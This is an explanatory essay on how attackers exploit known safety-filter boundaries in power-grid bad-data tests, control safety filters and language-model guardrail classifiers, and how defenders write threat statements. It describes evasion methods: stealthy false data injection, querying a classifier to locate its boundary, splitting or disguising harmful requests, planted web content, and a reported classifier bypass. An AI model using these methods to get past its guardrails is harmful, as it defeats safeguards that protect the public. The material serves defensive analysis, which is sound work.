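# Attackers who know where a safety filter's boundary lies, and how to defend against them

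## What a runtime safety layer does and where its boundary lies

A runtime safety layer checks a system's inputs, state or outputs while the system runs, and blocks or alters whatever it classifies as unsafe. Grid operators, aircraft designers and AI developers all use such layers, under different names, because checking a system beforehand can't cover everything that can go wrong in operation. A meter can fail, a pilot can faint, and a neural network can encounter a situation that nobody tested. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, add that these layers appeal to control engineers because a more complex main controller doesn't make the layer harder to verify, and engineers don't have to verify the layer again after updating the controller.

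The arrangement also concentrates the risk. Whoever can get harm past the layer has beaten the part that everyone else was counting on.

### Three kinds of layer

The control centre of a power grid has no direct view of the grid, only meter readings of voltages and power flows. From these its computers calculate a state estimate, the system's best calculation of its own condition. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, work with a simplified linear model in which the readings z depend on the state x:

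z = Hx + e

Here H encodes the layout of the grid and e is the error of the meters. There are normally more readings than unknowns, so the bad-data test can find readings that do not fit the rest. It uses the residual, the difference between a reading and the value that the state estimate x̂ predicts for it. If the combined residual, ‖z − Hx̂‖, exceeds a threshold τ, the test raises an alarm. A common cause is a broken substation meter, which reports a flow inconsistent with the readings around it and so makes the residuals jump. In the classic procedure, the software then discards the reading with the largest normalised residual and estimates the state again.

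Engineers set τ according to the rate of false alarms they will accept. If the errors of untampered meters are normally distributed, statistical theory gives the value that random error alone will exceed, say, one time in a hundred. This calculation does not account for attackers. Even so, residual tests are still the main detection method in grid operation, according to *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection* (Xiao and Weng, 2026).

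In a control system, the runtime safety layer is a safety filter. It sits between a machine and whoever or whatever controls it, and replaces unsafe requests with actions it calculates to be safe. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) divides the filter into a monitor that checks each proposed action, a fallback policy that can keep the system safe, and a rule for intervening. Some filters make the smallest correction that will keep the system safe, while others switch to a fixed backup manoeuvre. Many of the first kind use control barrier functions, which are mathematical tools for keeping a system inside a safe region. Lane keeping in a car is a familiar application. Another is the F-16's ground-collision system. Hobbs and colleagues describe a flight over Arizona in May 2016 in which a student pilot passed out in a hard turn and the aircraft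 fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The system rolled the wings level, pulled up, and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

The usual safety layer around a language model is a guardrail classifier, a model that reads the language model's inputs, outputs or both and blocks those it scores as harmful. Most people encounter one when it makes a mistake, such as when they ask a chatbot to explain a blood test and get a refusal or an answer from a weaker model. This is a false positive, a harmless case that the layer blocks or flags. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing this would cause many false positives. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company wanted to release the model for other uses while it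 refined the classifier.

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to do what its safeguards exist to prevent. It is universal if one technique works across a whole class of harmful requests. *SoK*, a survey of guardrails by Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), counts an attack as successful only if the guardrail allows the exchange and the output is harmful. Much confusion about jailbreaks comes from checking only whether the guardrail allowed the exchange.

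These layers share more than a name. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) proposes applying the safety filter from control engineering to dialogue. For example, an assistant giving advice about a microwave would specify a microwave-safe bowl before the user puts in the wrong one.

### The layer acts on a number

Each of these layers calculates a number and compares it with a threshold. The bad-data test uses the size of the residuals, a safety filter uses a value calculated from the estimated state and the proposed action, and a classifier uses a score. The filter boundary is where the layer switches from allowing to blocking. Because this boundary is defined in terms of the calculated numbers, it corresponds to something in the world only as long as they do.

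On the grid, the test checks whether readings are consistent, but consistent readings can still be false. Xiao and Weng describe the residual as the distance from the readings to the set of readings that the physics of the network permits. Readings that agree with one another but describe a grid in a different condition lie close to that set, so they give the test no reason to raise an alarm. A safety filter depends on its state estimate in the same way. *Stealthy Deactivation of Safety Filters* (Arnström and Teixeira, 2024) calls a filter deactivated when some action counts as safe for the estimated state but is unsafe for the true one. This can happen even if the filter's mathematics is correct. A backup may not help either, because a sensing failure that both share can invalidate the permission check and the fallback together, as the survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes.

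A text filter's scores can also diverge from actual harm, even with no sensor involved. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) tests this by appending retrieved documents that leave the safety of a request or response unchanged and counting how often the guardrail's verdict flips. If scores depended only on harm, the verdict would never flip. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) examines small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity, and finds that a routine update to the underlying model can shift their error rates even if the threshold stays the same.

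### Two boundaries

The harm boundary is the line at which real harm begins, and it need not coincide with the filter boundary. Hobbs and colleagues use a car driving at a wall. The car does no damage until it touches, so the harm boundary is the wall. But a car two feet away at 100 miles per hour has not touched anything yet either, and a filter that waited for contact would be worthless. What counts is whether the car can still stop. At speed v, with distance d to the wall and maximum braking a, it can stop only while

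v² ≤ 2ad

With 25 metres left and braking of 8 metres per second squared, a vehicle can stop in time only if it is travelling at 20 metres per second or less, so the filter must intervene by the time it reaches that speed. The safety margin is the distance a designer deliberately leaves between the filter boundary and the harm boundary. Here it must cover the braking distance plus an allowance for worn brakes and a slightly inaccurate speedometer. A larger margin causes more unnecessary interventions, so the F-16 system lets the pilot choose between normal buffers and a minimum setting for low flying, which gives less protection.

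No fixed line separates a coursework question about a pathogen from one that would help someone make a weapon, so developers have to judge where to draw it and write that judgement into rules and training examples. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company handled this in cybersecurity by knowingly setting its classifiers to block requests that were probably benign, so that only requests that look very clearly safe get through.

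Someone can therefore cross the filter boundary and still be some way from causing harm. Anthropic says this was true of a bypass that Amazon researchers found in June 2026. The technique got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic had an interest in calling the bypass minor, but comparing Fable 5 with other models is a fair way to argue the point. Several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration. The distinction had consequences, since the US government applied export controls to the model after learning of the bypass and lifted them on June 30.

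### What a threshold buys

Suppose 10,000 requests reach a guardrail classifier and 100 of them are harmful. The developer can choose between two thresholds.

| Illustrative setting | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked | Miss rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 10 of 100 | 20 of 9,900 | 10% | 0.2% |
| Strict | 2 of 100 | 200 of 9,900 | 2% | 2% |

The strict threshold catches eight more harmful requests but blocks 180 more harmless ones, or more than 22 for each extra catch. Two-thirds of the requests it blocks are harmless. In this example, one request in a hundred is harmful, which is a high share. If the share were one in ten thousand, the strict threshold would block about 200 harmless requests for every harmful one that arrived.

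The right setting depends on the consequences of each kind of error. Hobbs and colleagues contrast the F-16 with a lift. One pilot thought that a single needless pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off, leaving nobody protected. With a lift, doors that fail to detect a person in the way are much worse than doors that reopen for no reason.

Real operating points are close to the invented ones. *An Inline Control Architecture for Language Models in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2026) reports 2.7% false positives and 2.0% misses at its chosen threshold. Large public services usually need fewer false positives than that. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Perez and Sharma, 2026) reports a system that refuses 0.05% of production traffic. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), Fable 5 assessed its own conversations. At a 1%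 false-positive rate, it caught 78% of those that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These figures don't count harm that both missed. Some classifiers can hardly be tuned. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), a guardrail that reasons before its verdict put 99.8% of its scores at zero or one. When false positives were limited to 1%, it kept only about a tenth of its recall, the share of harmful cases it catches.

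Moving a filter's threshold reduces one kind of error, blocking harmless requests or missing harmful ones, but increases the other. A better classifier can reduce both. Anthropic attributes the roughly 85% drop in biology-related blocks after its August 2026 update to a shifted boundary and better separation of harmful from harmless requests.

A developer who cares mainly about misses might go further and use what *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) calls a pessimistic threshold, anchored to the lowest score among all known harmful examples. This threshold catches all of those examples, but it may miss unknown harmful examples that score lower.

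### Why a 2% miss rate says little about an attacker

The 2% in the illustration is an average over the hundred harmful requests that happened to arrive. An adaptive attacker designs the attack against a particular defence and changes it in response to what the layer blocks. Such an attacker searches for the two requests that get through, rather than picking from the hundred at random.

If every attempt had an independent 2% chance of success, an attacker who blindly repeated a request would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in fifty attempts, and an 87% chance in a hundred. Real attempts are not independent, and some requests may fail in every wording. But an attacker who learns from refusals can do better than blind repetition, and a wording that works may keep working until someone changes the classifier. After finding one, the attacker could face a miss rate close to 100%,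 while the rate measured on ordinary traffic stays at 2%.

*What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) formalizes the problem for AI agents. An operator who tolerates an expected level δ of unsafe outcomes over H steps can allow δ/H per step. A threshold calibrated on ordinary violations can meet that allowance. Against an attacker who knows the score and the threshold and can alter a limited part of the input, the operator must calibrate to δ/H − η instead, where η bounds the extra misses that the alteration can cause. This correction works only with a verified η smaller than δ/H, which is hard to obtain for a large neural classifier.

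Published scores often don't reflect worst-case safety. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness research, lists among the field's untested assumptions the idea that average robustness approximates worst-case safety. It cites work in which worst-case robustness fell below random guessing while averages improved. It is equally critical of treating a fixed set of attacks as a measure of safety. The index that Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced in December includes an adversarial test of models' refusals. This improves on testing only ordinary requests, but the test uses common techniques, and an adaptive attacker can try others.

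### Three ways to use a known boundary

Attackers usually know something about a filter's boundary before they begin. Textbooks describe the bad-data test, and Anthropic has published a detailed list of the harms that Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers are and are not designed to prevent. There are good reasons to publish this information, so defenders should assume that the boundary is at least partly public.

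One way to exploit a safety layer is false data injection, which means replacing true sensor readings with false ones. Arnström and Teixeira show how this can defeat a safety filter. The false readings make the machine appear further from danger than it is, so the filter accepts actions it would otherwise have corrected. The attacker needs access to the sensor channel, which on a power grid usually means getting into protected substations or the data links behind them.

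An attacker who cannot tamper with the layer's readings can still disguise harm so that the layer scores it as safe. The layer then receives exactly what the attacker sent but scores it wrongly. Anthropic warns that sophisticated actors make dangerous biology tasks look like ordinary research, which works because much legitimate research involves the same materials and methods.

Every alarm threshold tolerates some deviation, so the remaining way is to do damage slowly while staying below it. Liu and colleagues found that an attacker on the grid can increase the effect of false data by using the small measurement errors that state estimation normally tolerates. Similarly, an attacker can split a harmful request to a language model into several milder questions, none of which would trip a classifier that reads one message at a time. Attackers can also combine these approaches. In Arnström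 and Teixeira's attack, each false reading stays within the anomaly detector's tolerance while the error in the state estimate builds up.

### The order of the defence

The defender first states what the attacker is assumed to know, which readings or inputs the attacker controls, and how many attempts the attacker gets. Without these assumptions, a test result can't be interpreted, because nobody can say what kind of attacker the layer withstood. The defender then tests the layer against that attacker rather than ordinary traffic, measures how far the attacker can push the estimate or score, and uses that distance to decide how much safety margin to add.

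Widening the safety margin causes more false positives, which limits how far a defender can widen it. Beyond that point, the defender can randomise, which makes the attacker's knowledge less useful. In grids and control systems, this usually means moving target defence, which changes a system's parameters or its detector over time so that what the attacker has learned goes out of date. The last task is to watch for probing, since finding the boundary takes many attempts and most of them fail where the defender can see them. Batch-level monitoring, which looks for misuse across many interactions together, may still detect an attacker who spreads those attempts thinly.

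## Deciding what the attacker is assumed to know and to control

A threat statement sets out the attacker's assumed knowledge, access and budget, and usually fits on a page. Without one, two teams can report very different success rates for the same attack and both be right. In *SoK: Systematizing LLM Prompt Security*, Hong, Wu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 272 studies of jailbreaks and defences. They warn that papers may run nominally the same attack with a different query budget or helper model, which can change the measured success rate even though the attack works the same way. They therefore treat access and query budget as part of the security claim.

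Power grid engineers have the same problem. A test for bad meter data that works against an attacker who controls one meter may be useless against an attacker who controls forty.

### Assume the design is public

In 1883 August Kerckhoffs published six principles for military ciphers. One was that it should cause no trouble if the enemy stole the system. The mathematician Claude Shannon later expressed this as "the enemy knows the system". In the modern version, given by Petitcolas (2023) in *Kerckhoffs’ Principle*, a cipher's security must lie only in the choice of its keys, and its designers should treat everything else as public knowledge.

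Petitcolas also draws a wider lesson that any secret is a possible point of failure in a security system, so secrets should be few and easy to replace. This lesson is more useful here because most runtime safety layers have no key. The layout of a power grid is a very poor secret by that standard, because the operator can't move the substations if the matrix H leaks. A developer can retrain a guardrail classifier, but that takes work, and the new boundary may be in much the same place. The threshold of a bad-data test is easy to change, but only within the narrow range where false alarms stay tolerable. An attacker who doesn't know the threshold can assume a strict one and settle for a smaller effect.

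Secrecy is still worth having because the attacker must spend time and money to overcome it. Liu and colleagues point out that a grid's configuration changes often, through daily maintenance and unexpected equipment failures, and that normally only the control centre has the current version. A diagram stolen last month may therefore be wrong in the places that matter. A defender can reasonably include this delay when estimating how long an attack would take, but shouldn't rely on it to keep the layer secure. It helps to ask what would still stop the attacker if the secret leaked.

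### How much knowledge an attack takes

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology maintains a standard vocabulary for attacks on machine-learning systems. NIST (2025) calls an attack white-box if the attacker has full knowledge of the system, and black-box if the attacker has little or no knowledge and can at most send inputs and see the outputs. In a gray-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the model's architecture but not its parameters. Black-box attacks can be score-based, where the attacker sees the model's confidence in each answer, or decision-based, where the attacker sees only the final label, which for a guardrail classifier amounts to "allowed" or "blocked".

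The machine-learning terms for what an attacker knows also apply to a power grid's bad-data test, which is a formula. A white-box attacker on the grid knows the measurement matrix H and the threshold τ.

The 2009 grid result assumed an attacker close to that level who knew the grid's current configuration. Liu and colleagues mention a 2010 follow-up in which an attacker needed to know less to falsify a single power-flow measurement. In 2015, Jinsub Kim, Lang Tong and Robert Thomas showed that an attacker without a stolen model could infer enough of the grid's structure from recorded readings, since the layout determines how readings move together. The attacker does need a long recording, made while the grid's layout stays the same.

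Attacks on safety filters changed in the same way. Arnström and Teixeira's original attack required the attacker to know how the machine moves, which region the filter treats as safe, and how strongly the state estimate responds to each new reading. *Data-Driven and Stealthy Deactivation of Safety Filters* (Arnström and Teixeira, 2024) drops all three requirements. The attacker watches the sensor readings, the control actions and the estimator's predictions, and learns from them a substitute for the missing knowledge. In a demonstration on a standard balancing problem, the attack makes an inverted pendulum leave its safe region while the filter is running. The method also works on filters that don't use control barrier functions, which the original attack did not cover.

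Under these assumptions, seeing the residuals is as good as seeing the predictions, because anyone who has the readings can calculate one from the other. A plant that copies its residuals into a poorly secured maintenance log therefore exposes part of what this attacker needs.

In both domains, the attacker relies on eavesdropping instead of prior knowledge. The threat statement "the attacker does not have our model" is therefore incomplete without a description of who could record the data needed to build one.

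An attacker can often learn where a classifier's boundary lies by querying it. Early methods for fooling neural networks were white-box, meaning they required access to the model's internals. Later ones needed only confidence scores, and then only labels. According to NIST, recent black-box techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries against conventional classifiers, such as those that label images, though that figure may not hold for a guardrail around a language model. Hiding the confidence score doesn't prevent these attacks. In February 2026, researchers automated an attack on guardrail classifiers that uses only yes-or-no answers. An attacker can also develop an attack on a different model and then use it on the target. This often works because separately trained models tend to learn overlapping boundaries, so a provider that keeps its weights secret is still exposed through similar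 models that anyone can download.

NIST describes a history of defences that looked good against weak attackers and then failed against stronger ones, so it is risky to assume the weakest attacker who seems realistic.

A careful defender specifies attackers with two levels of knowledge. Testing against a white-box attacker shows whether the design is sound, and testing against a less informed one gives an estimate of how long a real attack would take.

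### What the attacker has to get hold of

An attacker who learns the model from recorded data still has to control sensors or their data links to inject false readings. In simulations by Liu and colleagues on a test grid with 1,122 meters, the attacker usually had to control ten meters to set one chosen state variable to a false value. Even ten can be hard to reach, because many meters sit inside protected substations.

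Fences matter less if the substation has a remote login. In December 2025 an attacker broke into at least 30 wind and solar farms in Poland. CERT Polska, one of the country's national incident-response teams, explains in its *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) that engineers typically run the grid connection substations remotely, with nobody on site. At every affected site the remote-access gateway faced the internet and accepted logins without a second factor. The team also had information that companies in the industry commonly reuse the same accounts and passwords at several sites. It is therefore a mistake for a threat statement to count meters one by one, because if forty meters share a password, an attacker who gets one probably gets them all.

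NIST covers only attacks on the machine learning itself and leaves break-ins of this kind to ordinary cybersecurity, so a grid operator has to get this part of the statement from its network engineers.

An attacker needs only an account to send a crafted prompt, and sometimes doesn't need one. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) lists seven kinds of attacker on language-model systems, from an ordinary user who sends prompts to an insider with access to logs and deployment settings. One kind controls web pages, e-mails or documents that the model will later read on someone else's behalf, and needs no account with the provider. The categories overlap, since a real attacker might begin as an ordinary user and then plant a web page for the model to read.

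Failure also has different consequences for these attackers. Someone whose prompt is refused loses almost nothing unless the provider counts refusals and suspends accounts. On a power grid, an engineer may check the meter after one unexplained alarm, and that could end an intrusion that took months to prepare.

### What attackers have done to real plants and grids

Stuxnet, the malware discovered in 2010 that sabotaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz, is the clearest industrial case of false readings hiding physical damage. *To Kill a Centrifuge*, a 2013 analysis by the control-systems specialist Ralph Langner, describes a version that recorded 21 seconds of normal readings from the system protecting the centrifuges against excess pressure. During the attack, it replayed them in a loop, so the plant appeared normal to both the operators and the alarm software. The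 attackers needed deep knowledge of the plant to do the damage, but they hid it just by replaying a recording.

The attack that caused Ukraine's December 2015 outage was much less subtle. A US government alert of February 2016 reported that intruders took remote control of systems at three distribution companies and opened circuit breakers, cutting off about 225,000 customers. They also wiped computers and corrupted communication devices at substations, which made it harder for staff to restore power remotely. A year later, malware automatically sent commands to circuit breakers and blacked out part of Kyiv for about an hour. It included a component meant to disable protective relays, which detect and isolate faults. The industrial security company Dragos concluded in 2019 that the attackers had hoped to cause physical damage when engineers restored power, but had failed.

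The Triton malware, found in 2017 at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia, targeted the runtime safety layer, the controllers that shut the process down when it becomes dangerous. The intruders tried to reprogram these controllers and did not need to deceive them with false readings. Some controllers went into their safe state and stopped the plant, which led the owner to investigate.

The Polish attack of 29 December 2025 mostly stopped grid operators from monitoring wind and solar farms. The attacker damaged controllers at the farms, which cut their connection to the operators, but the farms kept generating. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, called this a loss of view and control in an alert quoted by CyberScoop. In two cases the attacker also disabled protection relays. CERT Polska judged that losing all 30 sites at once would not have destabilised the Polish power system. In July 2026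 the UK and the EU attributed the attack to Russia's security service, the FSB, according to SC Media's *UK and EU attribute Poland power grid attack to Russia’s FSB* (2026).

The same attacker did more at a small heat and power plant serving about 50,000 residents. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* traces the route from a compromised wind farm through a private mobile network that the grid operator used for communications. After a week of reconnaissance, the attacker stopped the plant's controllers and locked staff out of them with a password. A steam turbine shut down, but customers kept their heat and electricity. Incomplete reconnaissance most likely kept the attacker from reaching some other equipment, but it did not prevent the turbine shutdown.

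Butrimas (2026) argues in *Should they (we) have known better?* that the victims had ample warning because the methods have been known since Stuxnet. That is right about default passwords and logins without a second factor, but less fair about the mobile network, which CERT Polska believes nobody had used in a real attack before.

A minister confirmed that a small British generator also suffered a cyber incident in July 2026. Zorz (2026), in *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days*, cites press sources who say the outage lasted four days and suspect Iranian hackers. Nobody has published how the attackers did it.

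Neither of the Ukrainian outages depended on false data designed to pass a bad-data test, and the British case can't count either way. No publicly confirmed outage has depended on such data, most likely because intruders who can open breakers or stop controllers have little reason to falsify readings. The record is weaker evidence about quiet manipulation that never caused an outage, since attacks can be hidden or misdiagnosed. The Polish attacker erased logs, and staff at the small heat and power plant first blamed the shutdown on a contractor's mistake. A grid operator should therefore fix its remote logins first, then defend against false data.

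### A threat statement for a grid operator

This operator is imaginary, as are its numbers. It runs 300 substations with 1,500 meters from one control centre.

The layer being defended is the bad-data test. It fails if false readings set off no alarm but shift the state estimate so far that staff who trust their screens would overload a line or leave an overloaded one in service.

The attacker knows the test, its threshold and the full grid model, including switch positions up to a day old. The operator counts only its passwords and cryptographic keys as secret, and it can replace all of them within a day.

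The attacker can read every measurement sent to the control centre and can falsify the readings from all 60 meters at the 12 substations that share one maintenance contractor's login. The attacker cannot falsify readings from the 40 meters that report over separate links with their own keys, or change software in the control centre. Someone who could change that software could open breakers directly, so a separate plan covers that case.

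The attacker has six months and government funding, but little room for trial and error, because engineers inspect the meters involved within an hour of an unexplained alarm. The attacker may also stop substations from reporting to the operator, but if three or more stop at the same time, staff treat it as an attack until they find another cause.

The operator rewrites this statement whenever it adds a remote connection or another contractor gets a login.

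### A threat statement for a model provider

This provider is also imaginary. It sells access to one language model and runs guardrail classifiers on both inputs and outputs.

The layer fails if someone finds a universal jailbreak that yields seriously harmful answers in a category the classifiers are meant to block. A single answer that gets past the classifiers but gives little practical help is logged as a near miss.

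The attacker has read the provider's published list of blocked topics, knows roughly how the classifiers work, and practises on similar models downloaded from the internet. The attacker doesn't have the classifiers' weights. The provider's own testers use the weights to run one white-box test before each release, to find out how much damage a leak of the weights would do.

Anyone with an e-mail address and a payment card can open an account. The attacker sees whether each request goes through but never sees the filter's score. The attacker can also plant text in web pages that the model reads for other customers. A separate statement of assumptions covers employees with access to logs or classifier settings.

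The provider assumes that the attacker has three months and can open 200 accounts. It suspends an account after 50 blocked requests, so the attacker can make 10,000 blocked requests in all. That is ten times the number of queries NIST gives as typical for conventional classifiers, so the provider does not assume that suspensions alone will stop the search. It also allows its testers 10,000 blocked requests.

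If a software fault exposes the scores, or accounts become much easier to open in bulk, the provider withdraws its test results until it repeats the tests under the new conditions.

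## Checking which false readings a power grid's bad-data test cannot see

In the imaginary grid operator's threat statement, the attacker can falsify 60 of 1,500 meters. Whether that is enough to evade the bad-data test depends mostly on where those meters are. The operator can work this out in advance because the test is a short linear algebra calculation with a known weakness.

### From readings to an alarm

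State estimation in power grids dates from Fred Schweppe's work in 1970. Overbye (2020), in *Least Squares, State Estimation*, gives a minimal example, a single line with a meter at each end. One meter shows 2.2 units of power entering the line and the other shows 2.0 leaving it. The simplified model ignores losses, so the two readings can't both be right. The least-squares method picks the flow that minimizes the sum of its squared differences from the readings. Here that flow is 2.1, which leaves each meter with a residual of 0.1.

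On a whole grid, the unknowns are the voltage angles at the buses. A bus is a junction where lines, generators and customers connect, roughly a substation, and its voltage angle is the timing of its alternating current relative to the rest of the grid. In the linear model, the flow on a line is proportional to the difference between the angles at its two ends. Only differences matter, so engineers set one angle to zero and estimate the others. Each row of the matrix H gives the effect of those angles on one meter. With m readings and n unknown angles, the estimate is

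x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz

where W gives each reading a weight of 1/σ², and σ is the typical error of that meter. Precise meters therefore count for more. The calculation needs at least as many readings as unknowns, and Kekatos, in *Power System State Estimation*, puts the usual number at 1.7 to 2.3 readings per unknown.

The alarm threshold follows from the accepted false-alarm rate, α. If meter errors are independent and normally distributed, the sum of the squared residuals, each divided by its meter's σ², follows a chi-squared distribution with m − n degrees of freedom. (The fit uses up the other n.) When all meters are equally precise, the threshold on the combined residual is

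τ = σ√χ²

where χ² is the value that this distribution exceeds with probability α. *Cyber-Physical Risk Assessment for False Data Injection Attacks Considering Moving Target Defences* (2022) gives 95% and 99% as the typical confidence levels, which means an α of 5% or 1%. In the grid software that Oracle's *Bad Data Detection* documents, this level is a configuration setting. Even 1% is not especially strict. An estimator that runs every five minutes would raise about three false alarms a day.

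### One faulty meter on three buses

This example uses invented numbers for a triangular grid with buses A, B and C and three identical lines. A meter on each line measures the flow, and two more measure the net power entering the grid at A and at B. Each meter has a typical error of 2 MW. Four of the five happen to be exactly right, which keeps the arithmetic simple. The fifth, on line A–C, is broken and reads 84 MW when the true flow is 60 MW.

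| Meter | True value (MW) | Reading (MW) | Value predicted by the estimate (MW) | Residual (MW) | Normalised residual, ignoring sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line A–B | 20 | 20 | 22 | −2 | 1.1 |
| Line B–C | 40 | 40 | 45 | −5 | 3.0 |
| Line A–C | 60 | 84 | 67 | +17 | 10.1 |
| Power entering at A | 80 | 80 | 89 | −9 | 7.3 |
| Power entering at B | 20 | 20 | 23 | −3 | 2.4 |

The broken meter's reading has shifted the whole estimate towards it, so even the good meters now have residuals. The combined residual is the square root of 4 + 25 + 289 + 81 + 9, or 20.2 MW. With five readings and two unknowns, there are three degrees of freedom, and the 99% threshold is 6.7 MW, so the alarm goes off. To find the bad reading, the software divides each residual by the size that ordinary meter noise would give it. Line A–C has the largest result, so the software discards that reading and estimates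 again. The remaining four readings agree perfectly, and the estimated flow on A–C returns to 60 MW.

The test misses small errors. If the meter on A–C had been wrong by 5 MW instead of 24, the combined residual would have been 4.2 MW, too small to trigger an alarm.

Published software examples follow the same two steps. In pandapower's *state estimation* tutorial, the user adds a false reading of 1.000 for a line on which another meter reads 0.888, and the residual test removes it. The manual page *Bad Data Analysis* shows a much larger error, which produces a test statistic of about 69,600 against a threshold of 10.

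On a large grid the combined test is less sensitive to a single bad meter, because that meter's error is a small part of a very large sum. With 1,122 readings and 300 unknowns, ordinary noise produces a sum of about 822, and the 99% threshold is about 919. A single meter would typically have to be off by more than ten times its usual error to push the sum over the threshold. This is a good reason to check the largest normalised residual as well as the total.

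### Why readings that agree get through

If line A–C really carried 84 MW, the other four meters would also show different values, because the flows and the power balance at each bus depend on the same two angles. All five readings would be consistent with each other, so the residual would be zero and the test would correctly raise no alarm. If an attacker sends the control centre these same five readings when the line is not carrying 84 MW, the calculation is identical and the test still raises no alarm.

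The test misses these readings because least squares attributes to the grid's state everything that some state could explain, so the residual contains only what is left over. If the false readings differ from the true ones by exactly what a change in the state would produce, only the estimate changes. Liu and colleagues proved for the linear model that such readings have the same residual as the true ones, and therefore pass the test whenever the true ones do.

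Lowering the threshold τ therefore only adds false alarms, because the attack leaves the residual unchanged.

The test has the same weakness on a small scale even without an attacker. Some meters are critical, meaning the state can't be determined without them. As Kekatos explains, a critical meter's residual is always zero because no other reading can be used to check it. A broken critical meter therefore always passes the test. The problem is probably worse on the local networks that deliver power to homes. *Vulnerabilities of Smart Grid State Estimation against False Data Injection Attack* (Anwar and Mahmood, 2014) describes these networks as having very few redundant meters, with estimates from past demand filling the gaps.

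### How many meters an attacker needs

Liu and colleagues tested the idea in simulation on five standard grids with 9, 14, 30, 118 and 300 buses. The meters measured the power entering at every bus and flowing on every line, and the simulated attacker knew H exactly. The number of meters the attacker needed to control depended on the attacker's goal and on whether the attacker could choose which meters to control.

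| Attacker's aim on the 300-bus grid | Meters needed, out of 1,122 |
|---|---|
| Any error at all, with a free choice of meters | 4 |
| A chosen error in one chosen angle | 10 or fewer in most cases, 27 at most if other angles may also change |
| Chosen errors in ten angles | 55 to 140 |
| Any error at all, with meters picked at random | 30% of them for about a 60% chance of success |

People usually quote the figure of four, but it comes from the most sparsely connected part of each grid, where a wrong value probably matters least to the rest. The last row is closer to the situation of an intruder who controls whichever meters a stolen password happens to open. Such an intruder does better on a large grid than on a small one. With 30% of the meters, the chance of success was about 60% on the 300-bus grid and 10% on the 118-bus grid.

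An ordinary desktop computer of the time found a suitable set of meters for any single angle in under three seconds, so computation is not an obstacle.

In their longer 2011 paper, Liu and colleagues acknowledged assuming that the attacker knows the configuration, controls the meters, and can get past experienced operators, who might notice that something looks odd. They also warned that false data based on the linear model may have limited impact on large power systems, where the approximation is less accurate.

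### Real grids are nonlinear

Control centres generally use the full alternating-current model, z = h(x) + e, in which the readings depend on the state through sines, cosines and products of voltages. Readings that fit the linear equations exactly fit this model only approximately, so they leave some residual. *Vulnerability Analysis and Consequences of False Data Injection Attack on Power System* (Liang, Sankar and Kosut, 2015) reports that the bad-data test detects an attack designed on the linear model if the attack is too large.

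In *A Cyber Security Study of a SCADA Energy Management System*, Teixeira, Dán and colleagues tested how large an error could go undetected by real control-centre software, which they ran on a simulated network of 14 substations. The software solved the nonlinear equations and checked the largest normalised residual. The researchers falsified the flow on a line with a nominal value of 260 MW. When they changed only that reading, the software missed errors of up to 20 MW but caught and removed those above 30 MW. When they changed seven readings from five substations so that all seven agreed, an error of 150 MW raised no bad-data alarm. At 200 MW the estimator failed to find a solution, which an operator would presumably notice.

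The researchers had calculated the seven values from the simplified linear model, which leaves out much of what the software took into account. The nonlinearity objection is therefore correct, but on this evidence nonlinearity gives the defender little protection. The experiment skipped the hard part of a real attack, since the researchers edited the readings directly in the software's database. They add that anyone with the necessary knowledge and access could most likely find an easier way to attack the grid.

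A related objection is that attackers never have complete data. Zhao, Mili and Wang (2018), in *A Generalized False Data Injection Attacks Against Power System Nonlinear State Estimator*, agree that a perfect attack on the nonlinear model is unrealistic, because the attacker would need the same estimate of the local state as the control centre, so they also analyse imperfect attacks. An attacker whose information about the grid is slightly wrong adds a small amount to the residual. The attack goes undetected as long as this addition is no larger than the gap between the normal residual and the threshold. The worse the attacker's information, the smaller the change that stays hidden. An operator can use the same calculation to estimate how much a given uncertainty would restrict an attacker.

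Xiao and Weng go further and argue that the limit doesn't depend on the attacker's knowledge of the model. They tested this on nonlinear grids of 14 to 200 buses, using only recorded readings and the general form of the power-flow equations.

### A wrong estimate is not yet an overloaded line

The most serious objection is that a false estimate does no harm until somebody acts on it. In the scenario researchers have studied most closely, false readings make demand appear to have moved from one part of the grid to another, with the total unchanged. The control centre then reschedules its generators to match. Real demand hasn't moved, so the new schedule may overload a line that looks fine on the screen.

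Liang and colleagues simulated this on a 24-bus grid. With the lines at their normal ratings, the attacker failed to overload any line in 38 scenarios, even with control of every meter. The attacker could overload lines only after the researchers halved all the ratings to represent a congested grid. In one such case, the attack overloaded its target and three other lines. When the attacker could change the apparent demand at each bus by no more than 20%, no attack on the uncongested grid altered the target line's flow by even 1%.

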